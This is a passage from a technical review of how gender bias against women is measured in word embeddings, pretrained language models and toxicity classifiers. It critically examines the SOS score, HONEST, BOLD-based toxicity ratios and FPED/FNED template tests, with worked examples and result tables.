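To validate the SOS score, Elsafoury and colleagues compared it with how much hate people report experiencing online. In a survey of 1,033 Americans aged 15 to 30, 44% of women, 61% of LGBTQ people and 60% of people from ethnic minorities reported experiencing it. For each embedding, the team calculated the Pearson correlation between these percentages and the three groups' SOS scores. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line.

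Each coefficient therefore comes from only three points, so a strong correlation can easily arise by chance. Unrelated numbers drawn from a normal distribution give a coefficient above 0.7 or below −0.7 about half the time. To be significant at the 5% level, a coefficient has to be above about 0.997 or below about −0.997.

The published scores allow anyone to redo the calculation, as in these four cases:

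| | Women | LGBTQ people | Non-white people | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey | 44% | 61% | 60% | |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.293 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.999 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 0.435 | 0.669 | 0.234 | 0.10 |
| 4chan and 8chan | 0.880 | 0.616 | 0.326 | −0.82 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 0.679 | 0.454 | 0.464 | −1.00 |

Across the 15 embeddings, eight correlation coefficients are positive and seven are negative. Three exceed 0.997 in absolute value, but one of those, for the Twitter vectors, is negative. These results only weakly support the paper's statement that the score correlates positively with published statistics.

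Elsafoury and colleagues do not treat the negative coefficients as failures. They argue that the survey should correlate positively with the embeddings least biased towards women and negatively with those most biased towards women, and that only their score produces this pattern. But they use the SOS scores to decide which embeddings are biased towards women. Since women reported the least hate of the three groups, an embedding that gives women the highest SOS score must correlate negatively with the survey. The pattern would therefore appear even if the scores were random.

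The team obtained similar results with surveys from Finland, Germany and the UK, but this adds little, because women reported the least hate in those surveys too. *Darkness can not drive out darkness*, an earlier study of five embeddings by Elsafoury, also used a 2014 poll about online harassment. With that poll, the vectors from Twitter, Urban Dictionary and 4chan correlated strongly and positively, while word2vec and the Wikipedia vectors had small or negative coefficients. With the surveys of online hate, the pattern reversed. Elsafoury took this to mean that embeddings trained on social media encode everyday abuse and those trained on news and encyclopedias encode extremism. That is possible, but with three groups, a new survey can flip every sign just by ranking them differently.

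### Whether the score tracks detection accuracy

A set of fifteen embeddings is better suited to testing whether embeddings with higher SOS scores make better or worse hate speech detectors. Elsafoury and colleagues expected embeddings with higher scores for a group to be better at detecting abuse of that group, so those with the highest scores for women would be best at detecting sexism.

They trained two kinds of neural network on four collections of tweets, keeping the word vectors fixed so that training could not change them, and measured F1. On the sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy, one of the four collections, the stronger network reached its best F1, 0.668, with both GloVe trained on Twitter, which has one of the higher scores for women (0.679), and the larger GloVe trained on web pages, which has one of the lower ones (0.318). With the 4chan and 8chan vectors, which have the highest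 score for women, it reached an F1 of 0.647.

Across the four collections and two networks, the correlations between SOS score and F1 range from 0.10 to 0.40. None is significant, because with 15 embeddings a coefficient must exceed about 0.51. The team ran the same comparison with WEAT, RNSB and two other measures. Of the 40 coefficients across all five measures, one was significant, for RNSB, and chance alone would produce about two. The team concludes that there is no evidence that the bias explains detection performance.

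The earlier study again gives reason for caution about small samples. The correlation between SOS score and F1 for one network on the HateEval collection was 0.974 with five embeddings and the longer swear-word list, but 0.100 with 15 embeddings and the shorter list. In *Thesis Distillation*, which also introduces a version of the score for language models, Elsafoury (2023) calls the effect of gender and racial bias on detection accuracy inconclusive and attributes this partly to the bias measures.

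F1 would also not reflect false alarms if the test tweets included few harmless sentences about women. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) makes a related criticism of WEAT, which researchers first used to show that bias exists in an embedding and later used as a predictor.

### Debiased vectors

The usual way to debias an embedding is to choose a gender direction, such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man", and subtract the part of each supposedly neutral word's vector that lies along it. In the invented embedding from the start of this reference, "woman" is (3, 4), "man" is (4, 3) and "idiot" is (0, 2). The gender direction is (−1, 1), and removing it from "idiot" leaves (1, 1). The cosine of "idiot" rises from 0.8 to 0.99 with "woman" and from 0.6 to 0.99 with "man", so the gap disappears but both words are now closer to the insult.

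The same subtraction probably explains why the scores in debiased word2vec are nearly equal, at 0.205 for women and 0.204 for men. Removing the gender component from the swear words makes them about equally close to "woman" and "man", so the near-tie mainly confirms that the method worked as designed.

Gender information can remain in word embeddings after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two debiasing methods and found that they could still recover a word's gender bias from its distances to other supposedly neutral words. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a reason. They proved that subtracting the gender direction can work perfectly for the word pairs that define it, but their proof does not cover other pairs. The difference between "policewoman" and "policeman" need not match the difference between "woman" and "man", so part of it can remain after the subtraction.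 A classifier that uses all 300 numbers in a vector could detect what remains.

Elsafoury and colleagues also worry that debiasing for gender may increase bias against other groups. After one of the DeSIP methods, the score for non-white ethnicities in the Wikipedia vectors rose from 0.234 to 0.354, but the score for white ethnicities rose more, from 0.169 to 0.314. Debiasing could have raised both scores just by moving the lowest or highest identity term, which sets the scale for all the others. Only the raw cosines could show whether words for non-white people had moved closer to profanity.

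### Word lists and word frequency

All these measures depend on word lists that someone chose. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias and traced their sources. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed them from psychology or other social sciences. Some lists contained stereotypes, such as one for "domestic work" that included "mom".

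They also tested how much the choice of word list matters. They trained embeddings on book reviews and measured how close six published lists of female words were to the average vector of a set of unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results on reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely on reviews of history and biography. They found similar variation in the Google News vectors. One of the lists begins "woman", "girl", "she", "mother", while another includes "nanny" and "socialite". Using the second list instead of the first on the history reviews would have led to a different conclusion about women from the same embedding.

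Elsafoury chose plain identity terms partly in response to *Bad Seeds*, which found that similar lists for women and men separate clearly in an embedding. That separation shows that the lists capture gender, but not that their distance to swear words is stable. Seven words per list is also few enough that one pair can create a gap. If "girl" scored 0.3 above "boy" and the other six pairs were equal, women would come out 0.043 ahead, close to the entire gap in the fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and news. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), an attempt to reproduce *Bad Seeds*, adds that word order and pairing may also cause instability in methods that match the words into pairs.

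Word frequency causes a subtler problem for cosine similarity, which divides the inner product of two vectors by their lengths. Ethayarajh and colleagues start from earlier findings that the squared length of a word's vector varies linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Suppose an insult's vector has length 2 and an inner product of 6 with each of two identity terms, whose vectors have lengths 5 and 6 because the terms occur at different rates. The cosines are 0.6 and 0.5, so the measure shows a bias even though the two terms have the same co-occurrence figures with the insult in the training text.

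They consider this a minor problem for "man" and "woman", which occur about equally often in most large text collections. It is probably a bigger problem for the SOS score, which puts common words such as "girl" on the same scale as rare ones such as "non-binary". Comparing women with men is therefore more reliable than comparing women with LGBTQ people.

To fix this, they propose using the inner product of a word's vector with the gender direction, without dividing by the vector's length. This also let them compare the vectors with the counts in the training text. On average, one common form of word2vec did not make most words more gendered than they already were in the text, but it did exaggerate the gender association of stereotyped words such as "nurse". The same method could show whether this form of word2vec also does so for insults.

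### Languages with grammatical gender

Elsafoury and colleagues used only English, where most nouns have no grammatical gender. In Spanish and French, every noun has a gender, and articles and adjectives agree with it. Feminine nouns therefore appear near many of the same words, which makes their embeddings more similar. On a measure like SOS, the Spanish word for "rubbish", *basura*, could score as closer to *mujer* ("woman") than to *hombre* ("man") simply because *basura* and *mujer* both follow *la*.

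Earlier researchers tried to separate grammar from social meaning in static embeddings. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended this work to BERT and similar models, whose word vectors depend on the sentence. They collected nearly 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French, half masculine and half feminine. They put each noun into ten bland sentences in which somebody mentions or observes the thing, and also took sentences containing the same nouns from Wikipedia. In the simplest version of their method, they estimate the direction of grammatical gender as the average vector of the masculine nouns minus that of the feminine nouns, then subtract it from every word's vector.

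Averaged over models and settings, this removed 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns and kept 82% of the gap between pairs such as *actor* and *actriz*, where grammatical gender also marks the person's gender. The bland sentences mostly gave a cleaner direction than the Wikipedia ones. Xiao and Li did not test swear words, and they caution that their results may not carry over to languages with three genders, such as German. They also criticise recent multilingual bias tests for failing to separate grammatical gender from the gender of people. A Spanish or French version of the swear-word score would need a similar correction before anyone could interpret a gap between women and men as a sign of hostility.

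## What pretrained models predict and write about women and men

BERT and similar models have no fixed vector for "woman" to compare with the vectors of swear words, so most tests of these models look at their predictions. Some tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, or have it fill in a blank. Others have the model continue a text about a woman or a man and then score the continuation for toxicity.

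The models in these tests have not been fine-tuned on labelled comments, so any link they show between women and insults comes from pretraining. A toxicity classifier built on them could inherit that link.

### Comparing paired sentences

BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, so it does not directly give the probability of a whole sentence. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, describe the usual substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. It became well known through CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. Researchers hide the words that the two sentences share, one at a time, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives them:

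score(S) = Σ ln P(uᵢ | the rest of S)

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the shared words. The words that differ between the two sentences stay visible throughout, so they affect the score without being scored themselves.

Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, used this method to adapt the SOS score from static embeddings to language models. The sentences follow the pattern "You are a dumb woman" and "You are a friendly woman". There are 78 identity terms and 21 pairs of adjectives, one rude and one kind, which makes 1,638 pairs of sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 generated the adjectives in response to requests for offensive words and nice words. The score is the share of pairs in which the rude sentence comes out ahead:

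SOS = pairs in which the rude sentence scores higher / all pairs

For example, suppose "You", "are" and "a" have the same probabilities in both sentences, but "woman" has a probability of 0.02 after "dumb" and 0.01 after "friendly". The rude sentence then scores higher by ln 0.02 − ln 0.01, or 0.69. The pair counts once for the rude side, as it would if the difference were only 0.001.

The gender words are the same seven for women and seven for men as in the static version, so each gender has 7 × 21 = 147 pairs. The published scores therefore correspond to these counts:

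| Model | Score, women | Score, men | Rude sentence ahead, women | Rude sentence ahead, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.476 | 0.510 | 70 of 147 | 75 of 147 |
| ALBERT | 0.448 | 0.435 | 66 of 147 | 64 of 147 |
| RoBERTa | 0.517 | 0.421 | 76 of 147 | 62 of 147 |

Elsafoury found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The largest gap, in RoBERTa, is 14 pairs. Even if all the pairs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The pairs are not independent, because the same 21 pairs of adjectives recur with every identity term.

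For the 14 gender words together, BERT scores 0.490, ALBERT 0.440 and RoBERTa 0.470, and the paper counts a model as SOS biased only if its score is above 0.5. The abstract's statement that all the models examined are SOS biased therefore doesn't hold for gender. It is based on the scores for race, religion, sexual orientation and disability, most of which are higher.

The same three models score 0.580, 0.541 and 0.606 for gender on CrowS-Pairs, so they do tend to rate the stereotyped sentence in a pair higher than the other. A model can apparently associate women and men with stereotypes without associating either with insults.

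### Attitude or word frequency

A score of 0.5 is neutral only if the rude and kind adjectives are otherwise interchangeable. The formula leaves out the adjective's own probability, so a rare adjective is not penalized for being rare. But the adjective still changes the probabilities of the words around it, for reasons that may be unrelated to the identity term. People often address insults to somebody, so "You are a" may be more predictable before "moronic" than before "caring".

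Grammatical errors in the test sentences also affect the result. One pair is "You are a moronic" and "You are a incredible", each followed by the identity term. If BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.9 before "moronic" and 0.05 before "incredible", that word lowers the kind sentence's log score by ln 0.9 − ln 0.05, or 2.9, relative to the rude one. The rude sentence would still score higher if "woman" were ten times as likely after "incredible" as after "moronic", because that would add only ln 10, or 2.3, to the kind sentence's score. Each pair of adjectives accounts for nearly five percentage points of the overall score, so a few such pairs could move a model across the 0.5 line.

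These faults affect women and men about equally, because both get the same adjectives. The gap between the two scores is therefore better evidence than the distance of either from 0.5. But the gap still reflects common phrases as well as attitudes. If the pretraining text often contains "caring mother" and rarely "caring father", the model will rate the kind sentence as more likely more often for "mother", which lowers the score for women. A model could have learned both more insults and more stock praise for women, and the two would partly cancel out. Adding neutral adjectives, such as "tall", would help to separate the two effects.

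Elsafoury acknowledges that GPT-3's word lists may be biased and that the sentences give no real context. Very short sentences can also be a problem. Klein and colleagues trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and gave it sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). The pronoun often did not move the vector for "plumber" towards the female side. That experiment concerned professions, but it suggests that a model may make little use of a single gender cue in a short test sentence. A small gap between women and men could therefore result from the test as much as from the model.

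The paper also checks the score against the surveys of online hate used for the static version. The correlation with the American survey is 0.996 for BERT and 0.55 for RoBERTa, but each figure again comes from only three groups.

### Removing profanity from the models

Elsafoury then tried to remove the bias with SentDebias, which subtracts unwanted directions from a model's sentence vectors. The directions subtracted were those along which the vectors of Wikipedia sentences containing the rude and kind adjectives vary most, found by principal component analysis.

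The gender scores rose from 0.490 to 0.782 for BERT, from 0.440 to 0.639 for ALBERT and from 0.470 to 0.734 for RoBERTa. Other scores moved in different directions. BERT's religion score fell from 0.540 to 0.361, and RoBERTa's race score from 0.490 to 0.285. On CrowS-Pairs, the gender scores of all three models fell.

Elsafoury interprets the rise as worse bias, but the score could also have risen if the method had erased most of the difference between rude and kind adjectives. The two sentences in each pair would then have nearly equal scores, and tiny leftover differences would decide which one scored higher. Since the SOS score records only which sentence scored higher, it could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The average size of the differences before and after debiasing would show whether this happened.

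Either way, the rise does not mean that the models became more hostile to women in particular, because the scores cover words for both genders and the paper reports the same pattern when it measures marginalised and non-marginalised groups separately. Oddly, no model's score changed at all on the Sentence Encoder Association Test, a version of WEAT for sentences, although Elsafoury notes that an earlier study of SentDebias did find changes.

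### The score and hate speech detection

To see whether the bias affects classifiers, Elsafoury fine-tuned the three models on six collections of comments and tweets. On the sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy, ALBERT reached an F1 of 0.884, RoBERTa 0.880 and BERT 0.871. Across the six collections, the correlation between F1 and the SOS score for women ranges from −0.999, on Wikipedia comments labelled for aggression, to 0.915, on Civil Comments. Correlations this strong can easily occur by chance with only three models, and Elsafoury calls the effect on performance inconclusive.

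The paper draws a firmer conclusion about fairness, which is that the bias affects how fairly the classifiers treat identity groups. It bases this on a positive correlation between the SOS score and the gap in false positive rates between those groups on Civil Comments. The figures for gender alone don't fit this very well. RoBERTa has the highest SOS score for women but the smallest gap between women and men, at 0.004, compared with 0.006 for ALBERT and 0.008 for BERT. All three gaps are under one percentage point, and the paper's limitations section reports that none of its correlations are statistically significant.

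### Filling in a blank

A forced choice between two sentences always ranks one as more likely, even if the model would be very unlikely to write either. Having the model fill in a blank shows which words it assigns the highest probability.

Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, wrote 15 templates, such as "The woman dreams of being a ___", and combined them with 14 female and 14 male identity terms. This gives 420 unfinished sentences in each of six languages. For each sentence, they took the model's K most likely completions and looked them up in HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words sorted into categories. The HONEST score is the share of completions on the list:

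HONEST = hurtful completions / (number of sentences × K)

They gave BERT-type models a single blank to fill, while GPT-2 could add several words and counted as hurtful if at least one was on the list. Some of the English results, in percent, with K = 20, are as follows:

| HurtLex category | BERT-type, women | BERT-type, men | GPT-2, women | GPT-2, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostitution | 5.51 | 1.13 | 9.36 | 2.50 |
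| Animals | 7.41 | 3.91 | 10.57 | 4.57 |
| Derogatory words | 2.77 | 6.36 | 10.43 | 12.21 |
| Homosexuality | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.36 |

The clearest difference is in words about prostitution, which are about four to five times as common for women as for men. Nozza and colleagues report that, averaged over languages, 9% of completions about women refer to sexual promiscuity and 4% of completions about men refer to homosexuality. The references to homosexuality for men come mostly from Italian and French. In English, they are slightly more common for women.

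These percentages are more useful for comparing women with men than for estimating rates of abuse. For the English BERT-type models, the nine categories add up to about 18% when averaged over the two genders, but the same models' overall HONEST scores are 3% to 6%. The abstract's figure of 4.3% hurtful completions also matches the average of the category percentages, so if the category figures are right, it probably understates how many completions fall into at least one category.

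The total also depends on language. For BERT-type models, the nine percentages add up to 19.5 for women and 16.5 for men in English, and to 25.2 for women and 49.8 for men in Romanian. These sums are rough because a word can belong to more than one category, but they make a single gender pattern across all six languages unlikely.

The word list partly explains the higher rate of derogatory words for men. HurtLex contains the Italian insult *cretino* but not its feminine form, *cretina*, so it misses some insults aimed at women. Nozza and colleagues blame such gaps for the difference and conclude that their results underestimate the problem. This explanation makes sense for Italian, but most English insults have only one form, and the English BERT-type models still produced more than twice as many derogatory words for men as for women. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey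 of bias tests, also lists gaps in the vocabulary among HONEST's weaknesses.

As with static embeddings, a word's meaning can make its association with gender hard to interpret. Several words for a prostitute denote women, so they fit "The woman is a ___" better than "The man is a ___" whatever the attitudes in the training text. But a model that suggests such a word for a sentence about an ordinary woman has a problem that word meanings alone don't explain, since "teacher" would fit just as well.

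*FairBelief* (2024) applied the HONEST templates to models of different sizes from several families and again found more hurtful completions for female identities. It used the same word list, so it extends the finding to more models but doesn't test whether the list causes the difference.

### Scoring the completed sentence

A completion can be insulting without containing any word on a list of offensive words. *Probing Toxic Content in Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (Ousidhoum, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a toxicity classifier on the whole sentence. Models had to fill in a reason for each of 1,000 everyday actions from ATOMIC, a collection of common-sense causes and effects, as in "A Muslim woman is cooking dinner because of her ___". The 378,000 English sentences, along with others in French and Arabic, varied the person's gender, race, religion and other traits.

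They knew that their classifiers might react to the identity terms. To reduce this, they first ran the classifier on each sentence without the model's completion and discarded the ones it flagged. That removed 9.55% of the English sentences, 18.25% of the Arabic ones and 83.55% of the French ones. Then they ran the classifier on the rest with the completions filled in:

| Model | Language | Flagged as toxic, women | Flagged as toxic, men |
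|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 20.05% | 15.13% |
| RoBERTa | English | 6.60% | 5.28% |
| GPT-2 | English | 6.66% | 5.49% |
| CamemBERT | French | 13.61% | 12.99% |
| AraBERT | Arabic | 4.66% | 8.86% |

The rates for women are about a fifth to a third higher than those for men in the three English models, nearly equal in the French one, and about half as high in the Arabic one. The French result is the least reliable because few sentences passed the filter and the French classifier's F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.78 for English and 0.84 for Arabic.

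The filter cannot completely remove the classifier's own bias. Suppose an unfinished sentence scores 0.45 with "woman" and 0.35 with "man", and the threshold is 0.5, so both versions pass the filter. If the model completes both with the same word and that word adds 0.1, the scores become 0.55 and 0.45. The classifier then flags only the sentence about the woman, although the model wrote the same thing about both.

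Five annotators also checked 100 random sentences in each language. Of the 100 English sentences, which BERT had completed, they judged 24 insulting, 13 stereotypical, 25 confusing and 38 normal. This confirms that BERT produced a good deal of objectionable text, but the sample mixes all the social groups, so it provides little evidence on whether the gap between women and men is real. Some of the objectionable sentences were not insults in the ordinary sense. For example, all five annotators considered "a black woman makes a snack because of her poverty" negative.

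Elsafoury criticises HONEST and this experiment for relying on free completions, many of which are confusing or irrelevant, and argues that this hides bias. Forcing the model to choose between a rude and a kind adjective avoids irrelevant completions, but it doesn't measure how often the model would produce an insult when completing a sentence freely.

Researchers still use fill-in-the-blank tests on these older models, often to study occupations. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, for example, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly BERT and related models link gendered words to professions.

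### Letting the model write on

Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 can continue a text to any length, which is closer to how people use them. *BOLD* (2021) is a widely used set of 23,679 prompts for testing such continuations, taken from the beginnings of English Wikipedia sentences. The gender part consists of 3,204 prompts about actors and actresses. Automatic tools score the continuations for toxicity, sentiment and "regard", which is how favourably a text portrays the person in it. Wikipedia's sentences about actors are fairly polite, so low toxicity after these prompts does not rule out higher toxicity after prompts from a web forum.

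Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, examined how much such results depend on the settings. They divided the mean toxicity score of texts from female prompts by that of texts from male prompts:

ratio = mean toxicity, female prompts / mean toxicity, male prompts

A ratio above 1 means the texts from female prompts score higher. For GPT-2 on the BOLD prompts, the ratio was 1.07 when the model wrote ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1.43 when it wrote fifty. With the HONEST templates, it was 1.27 at ten tokens and 1.23 at fifty. For short texts, changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, could move the ratio from one side of 1 to the other.

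The choice of scorer had an even larger effect. The team scored GPT-3's texts with both Perspective and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, over four combinations of length and temperature on the BOLD prompts. The ratio of toxicity in texts about women to texts about men was between 1.60 and 1.83 with Detoxify, which rated the texts about women as far more toxic, and between 0.83 and 0.85 with Perspective, which rated the texts about men as slightly more toxic. Two sentiment tools also gave opposite results for GPT-2 on these prompts. The ratio of sentiment scores was 1.03 with VADER, slightly favouring women, and 0.94 with a model based on DistilBERT, slightly favouring men.

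On the HONEST templates, the ratios were above 1 with both toxicity scorers, ranging from 1.22 to 1.88 for Detoxify and from 1.29 to 1.41 for Perspective. This agreement is somewhat better evidence of a gender difference, but two classifiers can share a bias, especially if people labelled their training data in similar ways.

A continuation can also score as toxic without being hostile to the person in the prompt. Detoxify gave 0.98 to a sentence in which a man rapes a bride, and 0.88 to one that begins with "the ladies" and ends by calling a man a fool. Both raise the toxicity score for women, although the first describes a woman as a victim and the second insults a man. Akyürek and colleagues recommend having people check some of the texts, and adding prompts that put the description before the gender, such as "Math is difficult for", to see which gender the model writes next.

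### Scorers that react to identity terms

Using a toxicity classifier to measure bias in a language model is partly circular, because the word "woman" may raise the classifier's score. Suppose a model writes "is a teacher" after both "The woman" and "The man", and the classifier scores the first sentence 0.06 and the second 0.04. The ratio is 1.5, even though the model wrote the same words. Akyürek and colleagues scored each prompt together with its continuation, because classifiers handle partial sentences badly, so their ratios include any effect the prompt has on the score.

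The best evidence that this matters in practice is about sexual orientation. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and scored its output for toxicity with Perspective. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the model's texts but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5.

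They then trained another model on a filtered version of C4, keeping only the documents that Perspective scored below 0.05, which were 22% of the original. The new model wrote far less text that Perspective rated as toxic. But among the texts that Perspective still flagged, 30.2% contained "gay".

This can happen even if the model doesn't write "gay" more often. Suppose Perspective flags 100 texts, of which 96 are truly toxic and 4 are harmless texts containing "gay". If filtering reduces the toxic texts to 10 and leaves the 4 harmless ones, the share of flagged texts containing "gay" rises from 4% to 29%. As a developer reduces real toxicity, Perspective's mistakes account for more of the toxicity it still reports.

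To estimate how many of these were mistakes, one of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. The exact shares are uncertain because only one person judged a small sample. A larger study with several annotators per text also found false positives. After strong filtering, its annotators considered most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 not toxic.

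Welbl and colleagues also compared human and automatic judgments of group differences, using prompts from tweets in African-American English and in a dialect more typical of white Americans. Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5 for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the others. When people rated a sample of the texts, the average toxicity was 0.11 for African-American English and 0.10 for the other dialect. The two measures aren't the same, and the human sample had only 100 texts per dialect, but much of the gap may have come from Perspective. The same comparison for women and men could test the gender ratios.

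For gender, the study instead measured how well each model predicted existing text, using the *BOLD* sentences about actors and actresses. It calculated the loss per token, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token, so a lower loss means better prediction. The original model had nearly the same loss for actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412). The models trained on filtered data did worse on both, but the loss rose more for actresses. The data was filtered using Perspective, so Perspective's bias may have passed into the language models. Another possible explanation is that web pages mentioning women contain more abuse and that removing more of them was correct.

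Even an equal loss would not have shown that the filter treated women fairly. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output lets through every text with probability at least ε, it cannot raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than

−ln(ε) / n

For a text of 100 tokens and an ε of one in a hundred million, the limit is 18.4/100, or about 0.18. A filter could therefore block nearly every text about actresses and still raise the loss on a text of that length by at most about 0.18.

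### Current models

Circular scoring is a bigger problem for recent models because they write little toxic text in response to ordinary prompts. *HALF* (2025) ran the *BOLD* prompts on models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3 and several small Llama models. The average toxicity score was 0.00101 for Claude 4 and 0.00121 for GPT-4.1. The highest average was 0.0023, for a Llama model with three billion parameters.

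When scores are this low, even a tiny effect of a gender word on the score would dominate the result. If the scorer added 0.001 to every text about an actress, the ratio for a model with an average score of 0.001 would double, although no reader could tell the difference. For these models, a difference in scores is therefore more informative than a ratio, though neither means much without human ratings.

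The gender differences that *HALF* describes are in vocabulary. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini used markedly more male-associated language after prompts about "American actors" and more female-associated language after prompts about "American actresses". Much of this difference could be ordinary agreement with the prompt, such as writing "she" about an actress. The two smallest Llama models produced unusually toxic text about some subjects, including Islam and sewing occupations. The toxic text about sewing, which is stereotypically women's work, is weak evidence of hostility to women.

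Newer models can still treat women and men differently, and the direction of the difference varies between models. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports a female and a male "inclusivity index" for each model. The male index was significantly higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.275 against 0.065), while the female index was significantly higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.311 against 0.013). GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference. These indices do not measure toxicity, but they are a reason not to assume that a gender gap found in BERT or GPT-2 persists, or has the same direction, in current models.

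## Swapping gender words in test sentences

An ordinary test set has the same skew as the training data, so a classifier can score higher on it by treating "woman" as a sign of toxicity.

Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote their own test sentences. They made patterns with a gap for an identity term, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", labelled each one toxic or non-toxic, and filled the gaps with about 50 terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in error rates between terms comes from how the classifier treats them. For example, a classifier that simply flags every comment with "woman" would wrongly flag all the harmless sentences with that word and none of those with "man".

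A single accuracy figure for the whole template set can still hide differences between terms. Dixon and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary Wikipedia comments and 0.952 on the template sentences, even though its false positive rates varied widely from term to term. In their chart of those rates, which seems to run from highest to lowest, "queer", "bisexual" and "transgender" come first, "female" is tenth and "male" is twelfth.

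### Adding up the gaps

To summarise such a chart, Dixon and colleagues defined the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates on all the template sentences, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates on the sentences with term t. If every term has the same error rates, both sums are zero.

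With two groups of equal size, the overall rate lies halfway between the two group rates, so the sum is simply the difference between the groups. Three invented classifiers show what gets lost:

| Classifier | Harmless sentences flagged, women | Harmless sentences flagged, men | Overall | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
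| C | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

A is worse for women, B is worse for men, and C is close to useless for both, but all three get the same score.

FNED is even easier to misread. A classifier that overestimates the toxicity of every sentence about women flags more harmless ones but misses fewer insults to women. Its FNED is high because it misses more insults to men than to women.

The sums also grow with the number of terms. Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 for their original classifier. With 50 terms and gaps of at most 1, a single training run could not exceed 50, so the figure probably adds up all ten of their runs. That would make the average gap about 0.15. The FPED fell to 52.94, or about 0.10 per term on the same assumption, when they added harmless Wikipedia passages containing the terms most skewed towards toxic comments to the training data. None of these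 figures is comparable with an FPED for two genders.

### Sexist tweets and abusive tweets

Park and colleagues used the method to compare women with men. They filled patterns such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" with pairs like "woman" and "man", and with offensive and inoffensive words. This gave 576 pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender word.

They trained classifiers on two collections of tweets. The first, which Waseem and Hovy began collecting, had about 18,000 tweets in this version, 33% of them sexist. The second was the 60,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues, with "abusive" and "hateful" merged into one label and "spam" and "normal" into the other.

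There were three network architectures: a convolutional network (CNN), a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sentence word by word, and a GRU with attention, which learns to give some words more weight than others. Each started from random word vectors, fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia or word2vec vectors trained on Google News. These are the averages of ten runs on the sexist tweets:

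| Architecture | Word vectors | AUC, tweets | AUC, templates | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | random | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.261 | 0.249 |
| CNN | fastText | 0.906 | 0.620 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| CNN | word2vec | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.305 | 0.263 |
| GRU | random | 0.854 | 0.536 | 0.132 | 0.136 |
| GRU | fastText | 0.887 | 0.661 | 0.312 | 0.284 |
| GRU | word2vec | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
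| GRU with attention | random | 0.868 | 0.586 | 0.236 | 0.219 |
| GRU with attention | fastText | 0.891 | 0.639 | 0.324 | 0.365 |
| GRU with attention | word2vec | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |

Because the sentences come in pairs, an FPED of 0.254 means the false positive rates for women and men differ by about 25 percentage points. Park and colleagues report that the bias was towards female terms in every experiment.

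The training data made far more difference than the vectors. Classifiers trained on the larger collection had an FPED of at most 0.045, and those that used fastText or word2vec vectors all had an AUC of at least 0.995 on the templates. Park and colleagues put this down to the collection's size, its balance and Founta and colleagues' more systematic way of gathering it.

Part of the contrast probably comes from the labels. The templates label "You are a stupid man" as toxic, and a classifier trained on abuse should flag it. But a classifier trained to recognise sexism can correctly leave it unflagged, and the template test counts that as an error. This lowers the AUC of the classifiers trained on sexist tweets and may raise their FNED. It doesn't explain their FPED, since "You are a good woman" is neither abusive nor sexist.

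The table is weaker evidence that pretrained vectors introduce gender bias. The GRU's FPED nearly doubled, from 0.136 with random vectors to 0.254 with word2vec. But the GRU with random vectors was near chance on the templates, with an AUC of 0.536, so its scores depended little on the words in these sentences, including the gender words. In the CNN, word2vec raised the FPED only from 0.249 to 0.263. On the abusive tweets, pretrained vectors sometimes raised the FPED and sometimes lowered it.

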